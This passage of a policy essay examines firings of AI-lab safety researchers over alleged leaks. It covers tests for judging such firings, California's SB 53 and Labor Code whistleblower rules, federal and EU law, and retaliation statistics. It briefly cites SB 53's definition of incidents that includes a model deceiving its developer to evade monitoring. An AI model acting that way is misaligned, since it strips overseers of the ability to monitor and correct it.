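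Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with this last point. She said colleagues had asked for her views on the ethics of product launches because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew she might delay or stop one. Her experience shows that a company can welcome an employee who objects, but she was describing objections made inside the company, while Achiam was worried about disclosures outside it. Zvi doubted that there was only one red line. Aschenbrenner's account supports that doubt, since he says HR warned him for sending a memo to OpenAI's own board.

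"Carte blanche" was an exaggeration, because the letter covered only information about risks and asked staff to use a proper process first, once one existed. Achiam still had a point, because the signers wanted staff to be free to go public until their company had set up that process, which had to include regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. Saunders also read the fourth principle as covering every kind of confidential information connected with a concern, which would include trade secrets.

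Saunders gave the example of an employee who reports a concern to a company that has promised an answer within 30 days. She hears nothing by then, so she talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible. A missed deadline is easy to check, but it is much harder to say whether the process has failed if the company replies on time and she finds the answer inadequate. The letter didn't specify who would decide. Saunders defended the fallback because companies have an incentive to design processes that keep everything quiet, and he thought nobody should need it if the process was fair.

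Zvi supported the first three principles but thought the last would do more harm than good. He suggested that an employee who sees a grave enough danger should break the rule and accept the consequences, though he thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist her. There may be no better company rule, because it is hard to write an exception for emergencies that people won't use in lesser cases. But this leaves the employee to bear the consequences of a warning that benefits everyone else.

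### Why the accusation is easy to misuse

If confidential information includes everything that isn't public, almost everyone who talks to outsiders about work will eventually break the rule. Suppose an employee sends outsiders 200 messages a year, and one in 200 contains something the rule, read strictly, forbids. A search of one year's messages then has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one breach, and a search of two years' messages has about an 87 percent chance. The company can truthfully say that she broke a rule, but the breach is weak evidence that she behaved differently from her colleagues.

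Safety researchers are especially exposed to this charge because they often consult outsiders. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had encouraged them to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. Aschenbrenner likewise said colleagues often shared ideas with outside researchers. Zvi reasoned that if Aschenbrenner's document was the worst thing OpenAI could find in his records, he was more careful than the typical AI lab employee. Zvi was guessing about the typical employee, but OpenAI could check by searching other employees' messages just as thoroughly.

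Beth Barnes is a former OpenAI employee whose work at METR depends on labs trusting her with their secrets. In a comment that Zvi also reprinted, she said she thought researchers held back criticism partly because a lab could respond by enforcing its confidentiality policies more strictly with them. A lab could do this without inventing a breach or writing a new rule, by holding critics to existing rules that it doesn't enforce on everyone else.

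The dispute over the three OpenAI researchers showed that the accusation is also hard to rebut in public, because neither side can easily publish the material. If the material was harmless, this would be a convenient excuse for the company. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, took the firings to show that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In a confidentiality dispute, the labs also control most of what the public learns about the alleged offence.

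According to Hilton, OpenAI staff signed agreements on joining under which they could lose their vested equity if the company fired them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. While this term was in force, a manager who attributed a dismissal to a leak instead of a disagreement could have put years of an employee's pay at risk. OpenAI later withdrew the term.

### Four checks on a firing for a leak

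An outsider can assess a firing for breach of confidentiality by asking whether a written rule already forbade what the employee did, whether the company enforced that rule consistently, whether the penalty was proportionate, and whether the company's stated reason has stayed the same. None of these checks is conclusive on its own. Companies have also fired people for leaks with no known connection to safety, and those cases give some idea of how companies ordinarily enforce confidentiality rules.

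The written rule should be specific enough for an employee to know what it forbids. In February 2025 Meta fired about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company. A spokesperson told Quartz that Meta tells staff when they join, and periodically afterward, not to leak internal information, "no matter the intent". OpenAI described a more precise rule when it fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. A spokesperson said company policy forbids staff to use confidential information for personal gain, including on such markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a 2026 Wired story.

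OpenAI did not reveal that employee's name or the trades, so it may have said little about the three safety researchers partly out of habit. But it did say what kind of thing the employee had done and which rule it broke, apparently without giving away any secret, and it could have said at least as much about the researchers. A clear rule is weaker evidence for the company if managers knowingly let staff ignore it, because employees reasonably learn what a rule means partly by seeing what happens to people who break it.

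To judge whether a company enforces a rule evenly, outsiders need to know how it treated colleagues who did the same thing without having raised concerns. Meta's firing of 20 employees for leaking shows that a large technology company will dismiss many people at once for this, so firing a leaker who is also a critic is not suspicious in itself. But the Meta firings are a poor comparison for most of the safety cases. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Says It Has Fired 20 Employees For Leaking Information*, reported that recordings of internal meetings and memos had recently reached the press, and sending a recording to a reporter is quite different from sending a draft to an academic for comment. Meta also did not say what the 20 had leaked or to whom, and some of them may have had ethical reasons that never became public.

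The prediction-market case is even further from the safety cases because the employee was allegedly seeking personal gain. It could help us judge how OpenAI treats a researcher who secretly sold model designs, but would help little with one who answered an auditor too fully. Public cases also make companies look stricter than they are, because a firing may make the news while a manager's warning leaves at most an email. The most useful comparisons are therefore with people who broke the rule and kept their jobs, and usually only the company knows who they are. Outsiders also need to know whose messages the company searched, since a company that reads only its critics' messages is enforcing the rule unevenly.

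Whether firing is a proportionate penalty depends on the value of the information, who received it, whether the employee tried to hide the disclosure, and whether she had already been warned about the same conduct. A company might reasonably fire someone for disclosing a training method once, but disclosing a project's start date would normally call for a reminder. A small leak can still be the real reason for a firing if the company fires everyone who leaks, as a deterrent. Proportion therefore has to be judged alongside how the company treated other employees who did the same thing.

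Whether the company's reason has stayed the same is the easiest of the four to check from outside, because it requires only the company's statements in date order. A company may add detail as it learns more. It is more worrying if the company drops its original reason, as Figure AI seems to have done with Robert Gruendel, or replaces a checkable breach with a loss of trust that nobody can verify. But a careful lawyer can keep a false explanation consistent for years, so consistency is weaker evidence for the company than a change is against it.

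### A planning document sent to three academics

Suppose Ruth, a safety researcher at an imaginary company, writes a ten-page plan for testing models that can do research on their own. She removes the name of an unreleased model but leaves in one sentence saying that training of the next model starts in March and that nobody has decided who may halt it. She then emails the plan from her work account to three academics for comment. Four months earlier, she had complained to the board that the company was rushing its tests. While looking for the source of an unrelated press leak, the company searches the messages of everyone on her project, finds the email and fires her.

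For two years, the company's handbook had forbidden staff to send out any non-public information without approval. A separate page for researchers encouraged them to get outside comments on drafts after removing "sensitive details", which it did not define. The March date was not public, so Ruth broke the handbook's rule. But she could reasonably have thought the page for researchers allowed what she did, so the company passes this check only in part.

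In the same two years, the company had caught four other researchers sending out drafts with similar details. Three got a reminder and one lost access to a project for a month. None of them had complained to the board. This looks bad for the company, but if it had picked one of the five at random to make an example of, there would still have been a one-in-five chance of picking Ruth. The details of the other cases therefore matter more than their number. If one of the four had also revealed a training date and received only a reminder, the company would need to explain why it treated Ruth differently.

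The penalty looks excessive. A rival might find the March date mildly useful, but Ruth hid nothing and had no earlier warning, and the academics say they didn't pass the plan on. The other half of her sentence, about who may halt training, would embarrass the company but wouldn't help a competitor much. If that half angered managers more, they were probably punishing criticism more than protecting a secret.

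Ruth's dismissal letter mentions only the March date. Two months later, the company tells her lawyer that she had also been disruptive, and the only disruption in her file is her complaint to the board. These facts suggest a mixed motive. Ruth did break a rule, but she would probably have received only a reminder if she hadn't complained.

That conclusion would be reversed if she had left a new training method in the plan and the company had already fired two engineers with no history of complaints for sending out something similar. Her complaint would then be little reason to doubt the company's explanation.

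### What an independent reviewer could establish

A reviewer bound to secrecy, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could apply the checks without publishing any secrets. She could read the document Ruth sent, find out whether its contents were already public, and compare the date of the email with the dates of the rules. She could also find out how many colleagues had done the same thing and what happened to them. She could then report publicly that Ruth had disclosed one item of modest commercial value, that the company's rules conflicted, and that four colleagues had kept their jobs after similar breaches.

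Saunders proposed something similar for safety concerns. He wanted an independent organisation that would protect confidential information but have enough standing to say publicly that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue. In Senate testimony that September, Saunders (2024) also called for an independent oversight organisation. Such an organisation could also examine disputed firings. In Tomek Korbak's case, it could compare his messages to METR with the terms on which OpenAI had given METR access.

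A reviewer would have more trouble determining motive. She could read what the decision-makers wrote to each other, but they may have talked in person or used disappearing messages themselves. With only a handful of similar cases to compare, she might have to report that the company treated the employee unusually harshly and that she couldn't tell why. With her adviser's help, she could probably tell whether a leaked method was valuable, but not whether a rival had used it.

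The reviewer's findings would also depend on her terms of appointment. If the company chose which files she saw, she could miss the cases of colleagues who received only a reminder, so she would need the power to request records and interview people herself. She would also need to publish her conclusions with only real secrets removed, which Google did not do after its review of Timnit Gebru's departure. Either side might refuse such a review on legal advice, because the findings could be used in a lawsuit, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of having something to hide.

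## What whistleblower law protects and how courts test an employer's reason

A court can do most of what an independent reviewer would do, and can also force both sides to hand over documents. But it will examine a company's motive only if the employee made what lawyers call a protected disclosure, meaning that a law protects both what she reported and her choice of whom to tell. Attaullah Baig's first complaint against Meta failed at this step, before the court examined why the company dismissed him. No general American law forbids firing someone for an important warning, so an employee's protection depends on which of several statutes applies to her case.

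### What SB 53 protects

The whistleblower provisions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. They bind frontier developers, companies that have trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They protect only a "covered employee", defined as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury or damage, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

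California's SB 53 almost certainly protects a researcher who tests models for deception, but probably not an engineer who speeds up the training code and happens to see an alarming log. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. "Illusion" is a bit strong, since other employees can still use an older California law, though it protects fewer kinds of warning.

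A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed acts, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage.

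This excludes a lot of serious harm. If a model helped swindlers take $5,000 from each of 10,000 pensioners, the $50 million loss would be spread over thousands of incidents, so an employee who predicted it could not use the catastrophe provision. Ryan Beiermeister's objections to ChatGPT's adult mode would hardly have fitted it either. But an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen or be right about it.

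Covered employees can also report that the company has broken SB 53, regardless of the number of likely victims. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Employees can now report a broken promise on testing, which was Jacob Hilton's worry in 2024, as a breach of the law. This may be the more useful protection, since it is much easier to show that a company skipped a promised test than that 50 people might die as a result.

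SB 53 protects these reports only if they go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who is authorized to investigate or fix the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists, academics or independent evaluators.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least quarterly, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, thought the law fell short overall but credited it with creating a secure channel and making companies post notices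 of employees' rights. The law doesn't set a standard for the investigation, so a company could send the monthly updates while investigating very little.

### The older California law

Employees outside SB 53's narrow group can rely on Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to California employers generally. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) explained for the California Supreme Court that the section protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. They can give it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they can also give it to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

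The main limit is that the employee must be reporting a suspected violation. Under this section, a warning that "our model could help someone make a virus" is protected only if she reasonably believes that what the company is doing breaks some rule. But she can report a suspected violation of SB 53 even if she isn't a covered employee. A report can also be protected even when the person who receives it already has the information, as the California Supreme Court held in 2023 in a case about a nightclub bartender's unpaid wages.

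### The two steps in court

Once an employee shows she made a protected disclosure, the court turns to why the company fired her. Wallen Lawson's case shows how much the court's test for that reason matters. Lawson stocked and promoted PPG's paint in Lowe's stores in Southern California. He said his supervisor told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not do it. PPG investigated and ended the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him. Lawson was missing his sales targets and scoring badly in evaluations. Some months later, the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended firing him, and PPG did.

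A federal judge threw out Lawson's claim using a test that the US Supreme Court had devised in 1973 for discrimination cases. Under that test, the employee first makes a basic case, the employer then offers a legitimate reason, and the employee must prove that the reason is a pretext. Lawson could not prove that because his sales figures were poor. The federal appeals court asked California's highest court whether this was the right test for whistleblowers, and Kruger answered that it was not.

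The right test is in Section 1102.6, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, and has two steps. First, the employee must show "by a preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, that retaliation for the disclosure was a contributing factor in the dismissal. Then the employer must show "by clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 uses the same two steps for covered employees.

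The employee therefore does not have to prove that the company's reason is false. Kruger wrote that an employee passes the first step by showing that the employer had a retaliatory reason, even if it also had a genuine one. This approach suits mixed-motive dismissals, where the old test made judges look for a single true reason that might not exist. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers, warns that the ruling makes these claims harder for them to defend against.

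The company can still win at the second step by showing that it would have fired the employee anyway. Justia's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense*, the instruction judges give juries on this point, refers to a standard of "highly probable". If jurors think there is a 65 percent chance that the company would have fired the employee anyway, that would be enough for it to win an ordinary civil dispute. It probably isn't enough here, though the law does not put a percentage on the standard. An employer has a good chance of meeting the standard if it has fired everyone else who did the same thing, but will struggle if it usually sends a reminder.

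### Murray v. UBS and the question of intent

Federal courts use nearly the same two steps under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law Baig relied on. In *Murray v. UBS*, a bank fired Trevor Murray, a research strategist, after he told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant his reports. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court had not required him to prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0 on 8 February 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. An employee has to prove that the report contributed to the firing, but not that the employer acted out of hostility.

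JD Supra illustrates the difference with an example. UBS might have fired Murray because it resented his complaint, or because it believed he would be happier in a job without financial regulation. In both cases, his complaint contributed to the decision. An AI company could likewise fire a safety researcher without malice, because managers sincerely concluded from her reports that she would be happier elsewhere. Under the federal rule, that would still count against the company.

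It is less clear whether California's rule goes as far. Two years before *Murray*, Kruger accepted that liability under Section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent. But Kruger may have meant only that the report had to be one of the reasons for the decision, while the Supreme Court was rejecting a requirement to prove something like animosity. A company whose managers had clearly liked the employee would have an incentive to argue that the two rules differ.

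The courts also disagree about how small a contribution is enough. Murray's jury was told that his report counted if it "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision, according to Employment Law Worldview's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds SOX Whistleblowers Not Required to Show Retaliatory Intent*. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out his verdict a second time, reasoning that a report can tend to affect a decision without actually affecting it. Yet Kruger had quoted a very similar definition with approval in *Lawson*. An employee with weak evidence of causation may therefore do better under California law than before a federal court in New York.

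### The 90-day presumption

California makes the first step easier when the firing comes soon after the report. Under Senate Bill 497, which took effect in January 2024, a court presumes retaliation if the employer punishes an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, including a disclosure under Section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason.

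The presumption is useful but limited. It applies only to protected complaints, so a company can fire someone the day after she complains to a newspaper without triggering it. A firing on the 91st day can still be retaliation, even though the presumption no longer applies. An employer could wait out the period, but it would have to keep working with someone it wanted to fire.

SB 53 has no 90-day rule of its own. The 2024 presumption refers to the chapter of the Labor Code that contains Section 1102.5, while SB 53's protections are in a new chapter. A covered employee who reports a breach of SB 53 can probably claim the presumption by suing under both SB 53 and Section 1102.5, but one who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule may not be able to claim it.

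### What an employee can do with a trade secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers a narrow immunity. An employee can disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include it in a court filing made under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document containing it under seal.

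For most employees, the lawyer is the most important person on this list, because someone who isn't sure whether a test report shows a violation can ask a lawyer before deciding whether to approach the Attorney General. The immunity does not cover sending the report to a journalist, an academic or a friend at a think tank, however discreet they are. It also doesn't excuse breaking into files the employee had no right to open, and on its face it doesn't cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law.

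The immunity also protects only against being sued or prosecuted over the secret, so an employee fired for sending files to her lawyer would need another law, such as Section 1102.5, to challenge the firing.

### The federal bill and European protection

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, when they report a breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026)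 calls it the most robust protection yet drafted for AI employees and notes that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, mainly for government staff.

An employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could then take the same 180-day route to federal court that Baig used. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay and her legal costs.

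None of this is law. The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions of that bill in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its version, but the Senate still had only its committee's version. There is no public sign that the amendment has been enacted since. If Congress does not pass the original bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce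 it.

European law protects workers more in some ways. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, which set 2 August 2026 as the start date. Once a worker shows that she made a proper report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted on other, justified grounds. This presumption in the worker's favor has no 90-day limit. A report that meets the directive's conditions is lawful even if it contains trade secrets. But the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, and a researcher employed in San Francisco probably can't use it just because her company sells a chatbot in France.

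| Law | What the employee can report | Who can receive it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | In force, for covered employees |
| Section 1102.5 | A suspected breach of any statute, rule or regulation | A government agency, a superior, a colleague who can investigate, or a public inquiry | In force, for employees generally |
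| Federal AI bill | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or an unaddressed danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Not enacted |
| EU directive and AI Act | A breach of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Due to apply since 2 August 2026 |

### A security memo sent to the board

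Suppose an employee, like Leopold Aschenbrenner, tells directors that the company's security would not stop a foreign government from stealing its models. HR gives him a warning for it, and months later the company fires him over a planning document he had shared with outside researchers.

Aschenbrenner's first difficulty would be the subject of his memo. Under Section 1102.5, he would need reasonable cause to believe that the poor security broke some rule. In 2023, when he says he wrote the memo, no law specifically required an AI company to guard its weights against spies. He might have argued that the company was misleading investors or failing to protect customers' data, but only if he had reported that. Baig's first complaint fell short on this point.

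An employee who wrote the same memo in 2026 would be better protected. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights. If the memo showed that the company was not following its framework, the employee would be reporting a breach of the law. If the framework was vague and the company had technically followed it, he would instead have to show that there was a catastrophic danger and that he was a covered employee. Grassley's bill would protect him even better, because it lists security lapses that could let someone steal a leading model.

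The board is probably an acceptable recipient. Directors supervise the chief executive and so have indirect authority over everyone below. A company could object that directors don't manage a junior researcher in the ordinary sense and usually aren't employees themselves. A court seems unlikely to accept this, since the law would then protect a complaint to a team leader but not one to the people who can dismiss the whole management. If the employee had also shown the memo to executives, as Aschenbrenner says he did, he would have a second protected report that avoids this objection.

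If the disclosure is protected, the written warning could be very strong evidence at the first step, because if the company counted it towards the dismissal, the memo was a contributing factor almost by definition. The employee would not have to prove that the complaint about the planning document was a pretext. The 90-day presumption might not cover a dismissal months after the memo, but it could cover the warning if HR issued it within days and the court regarded it as punishment.

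The company would then have to show it was highly probable that it would have fired Aschenbrenner over the document alone. Its best evidence would be records of how it had treated colleagues who shared similar material. Aschenbrenner says someone at the company told him that without the memo he would have received only a warning. If someone did, the defence would be close to hopeless. If that person denied it under oath, the jury would have to decide whom to believe.

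### Safety information sent to an outside evaluator

Suppose a researcher thinks an independent evaluator needs certain details about a model to understand an accident, and sends them. The company says he had no permission and fires him, much as OpenAI reportedly did with Tomek Korbak. The information may be accurate and important, and it may concern the kind of catastrophe SB 53 describes.

His claim would still probably fail before the court reached either of the two steps, because he told the wrong person. A private evaluator such as METR is not the Attorney General, a federal authority or his boss. It is not a government agency or a public body under Section 1102.5 either, and Grassley's bill would not help him. Without a protected disclosure, the 90-day presumption would not apply. Even if he proved that he had followed his instructions exactly, the firing could still be legal, because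 an at-will employer can generally fire someone for an unfair or mistaken reason.

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved. Yet it does not protect employees who talk to those evaluators. The legislature may have had a sensible reason, since a public authority has duties of secrecy, while anyone can call themselves an evaluator. It could have avoided most of that problem by protecting disclosures to evaluators the company itself had invited in.

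The researcher could have a better claim if he had first told his manager that the company was giving the evaluator a false picture of the accident. If he reasonably believed this would lead to a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk, he was reporting a suspected breach of SB 53 to a person with authority over him, and that report is protected. Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law, so he could have a claim if managers ordered him to help with the false statement and fired him for refusing.

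In those cases the company would cite his message to the evaluator as its defence. The court would ask whether the company would have fired him for the message even if he had never complained to his manager. He could also have reduced the risk by sending the same information to the Attorney General, but the firing might still be lawful if the company could show that it fired him only for telling the evaluator.

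The gap will probably matter more as outside checks become common. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and two of the three main AI bills in Congress would have independent organisations do the testing. Many more employees will then have to decide how much to tell an auditor. Unless lawmakers add auditors to the list of protected recipients, employees will often be safest saying nothing without written permission.

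### Employees who resign first

An employee who resigns after a warning or a demotion will usually have to prove constructive discharge to recover the pay she lost by leaving, and this is hard to prove in California's courts. In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), an employee who had complained of illegal conduct at a brewery resigned after a poor performance review. The state's Supreme Court held that a bad rating or a demotion, even with a cut in pay, does not by itself amount to constructive discharge.

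She can still complain about the demotion, because the law also forbids retaliation short of firing. But that claim may be worth much less money, so lawyers will be less willing to take it for a share of the winnings. A company that wants a critic to leave therefore runs less legal risk by giving her dull work and leaving her out of meetings than by firing her. A safety researcher may resign over such treatment long before a court would call it intolerable.

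### Why few disputes end in a public finding

Even an employee with a strong claim may never get a public ruling. Many American employers make new staff agree to take any dispute to an arbitrator, who usually hears the case in private and need not publish a decision. Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt, which is one reason Baig's case is in open court. SB 53 does not mention arbitration, and federal courts blocked an earlier California attempt to stop employers from requiring it. Grassley's bill would bar employers from using such agreements against AI whistleblowers, which Sayidali and colleagues count among its strengths.

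Most cases that avoid arbitration settle. A company that settles doesn't have to show its internal messages to the employee's lawyers, and the employee gets money without the risk of losing. Settlements generally require silence about the case. Since 2022, California has barred settlements of filed claims from hiding the facts of workplace harassment or discrimination, or of retaliation for reporting them. That law would have helped the public learn about a case like Margaret Mitchell's if she had sued over discrimination and settled, but it does not cover a researcher who says her employer fired her for warning about a dangerous model.

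SB 53 exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. This protects the employees, but readers may learn that several people reported a serious danger without learning which company they worked for.

Employees who insist on a trial can wait years for a final result. PPG fired Lawson in 2017, and the state's Supreme Court took until 2022 to settle which test applied to him, without deciding whether the company had retaliated. UBS fired Murray in 2012. He won before a jury and then unanimously at the U.S. Supreme Court, but in 2025 he was facing a new trial. Few AI researchers would want to spend thirteen years in a dispute over a job, especially when their field may be unrecognisable within three years.

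SB 53 offers a faster route by letting a covered employee ask a California court for a temporary order, which might put her back in her job while the case continues. A judge would look at some of the evidence within weeks or months. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the firing would deter her colleagues from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. However, the company could still fire her for conduct unrelated to her claim, and she would return to work among managers who had just fired her.

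## How often people who report wrongdoing lose their jobs

The disputed firings at AI companies can't show how risky it is to raise a concern there, because nobody knows how many employees raised one and kept their jobs. Researchers have better figures for other industries, but these range from about 1 percent to 82 percent, mostly because they measure different things.

### Employees who exposed corporate fraud

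The highest figure comes from Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits against American-listed companies from 1996 to 2004 and kept the 501 against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and some other kinds that didn't fit. That left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They searched the news, finding about 800 articles per case, to work out who had first brought each one to light. Employees did so in about one in six of the cases that the company's own management had not revealed first.

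One study covered 27 employee cases in detail. In ten, the employees stayed anonymous. In 14 of the other 17 (82 percent), the employee lost the job, quit under duress or ended up with significantly altered responsibilities. One executive accounts for more than one case and another case had two whistleblowers, so counting people rather than cases gives 13 of 16. Even if the 17 cases had been a random sample, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 94 percent.

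Some of the 14 are not obvious victims of retaliation. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence and may have come forward to limit his own liability. Carl Vogel resigned as chief executive of ICG soon after forcing it to reveal its misconduct, and within a year he was chief executive of another company. But the table also lists William Kerley, the finance chief of JDN Realty, as having kept his job, although he won $2.3 million in a wrongful-dismissal suit. The case of George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, is probably the most like those at AI companies. He came across misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards. His co-workers shunned him and he left, probably with a payment, and he later said he wouldn't do it again.

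The sample over-represents employees who were right. A worker whose accusation was false, or whose company quietly fixed the problem, would not appear in it. Dyck and colleagues think their figures understate how much employees usually suffer for speaking up, because those who expected to suffer most would have kept quiet. That is plausible, but these employees also damaged their companies far more than a typical complaint does, which gave managers more reason to punish them.

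It is also unclear how often the disclosure caused the job loss. In five of the 17 cases the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had fired these people for complaining internally or they had gone public in revenge for an unrelated firing. The researchers also didn't compare the whistleblowers with colleagues who kept quiet, some of whom presumably lost their jobs too when the scandal broke. Among outside auditors, half of the 16 who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. Auditors aren't employees, but this is better evidence that exposing a fraud itself causes people to lose work.

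### What employees say in surveys

Workplace surveys cover far more people and much more ordinary complaints. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), which runs the best-known series, found in 2023 that 46 percent of people worldwide who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation. Jaeger notes that the figure was the same in 2020. VCU's *Compliance Corner* describes one edition that surveyed more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries.

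American figures have varied more. In a 2011 survey described by the CFA Institute, 22 percent of those who reported wrongdoing said they had faced retaliation. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) put the figure at 44 percent, up from 22 percent in 2013. That doubling probably overstates any change in managers' behavior. The share of employees who reported the misconduct they saw had also risen, to 69 percent, so the later survey may have included more people from hostile workplaces who would previously have kept quiet. A change in the sample or the questions could also explain some of the increase.

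All these figures rely on employees' own judgement of whether they faced retaliation. Someone who gets a poor review after complaining may wrongly blame the complaint, while someone else may never find out that she was denied a promotion because she complained. Retaliation can also mean anything from being shunned to being fired, and the headline percentages don't separate mild cases from severe ones. Surveys of people in work also miss anyone who lost a job for complaining and hasn't found another.

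EY's *Global Integrity Report* has a much lower figure, 16 percent, for employees who said they had faced retaliation or seen someone suffer for reporting misconduct. Among board members, who hear about more cases, the figure was four in ten. The 16 percent is not a rate of retaliation per report, because many employees may never have made a report or known anyone who did.

Fear also keeps some people from reporting misconduct. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million employee responses from 98 companies, found that half of those who witness misconduct don't report it. According to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, it also found that 59 percent of respondents who would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Companies that let an outsider survey their staff about ethics are probably better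 than average, so the fear may be worse elsewhere.

### Complaints to the Labor Department

Attaullah Baig first took his complaint against Meta to OSHA, which handles retaliation claims under about twenty federal laws. In fiscal 2023, OSHA reached 3,649 determinations and found merit in 23 complaints, or 0.6 percent. The rate over six years was similar. As of March 2026, the 2023 statistics were the newest that OSHA linked to in its data catalogue.

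| Outcome | All laws, 2023 | All laws, 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 23 (0.6%) | 203 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Settled | 868 (24%) | 4,570 (24%) | 156 (19%) |
| Dismissed | 2,154 (59%) | 10,808 (57%) | 466 (58%) |
| Withdrawn | 562 (15%) | 3,097 (16%) | 83 (10%) |
| Moved to federal court | 42 (1%) | 325 (2%) | 89 (11%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 19,003 | 803 |

In 2023, the parties settled about 38 complaints for every one OSHA upheld, and the agency counts a settlement as a positive outcome for the employee. The 99 percent of complaints that OSHA didn't uphold therefore shouldn't all be treated as false. Employers have the most reason to settle when the evidence against them is strong, which removes many of the best cases before anyone rules on them. A settlement doesn't prove retaliation, though, because some employers pay to get rid of a weak complaint.

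The other outcomes are hard to interpret too. An employee may withdraw a complaint because she has found a new job or because she has realised she was wrong. OSHA may dismiss a complaint because it came too late or because the law doesn't cover what the employee reported. Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws* explains that OSHA describes cases that move to federal court as "kicked out". OSHA makes no finding in these cases, which are a small share overall but one in nine under Sarbanes-Oxley, the law Baig used.

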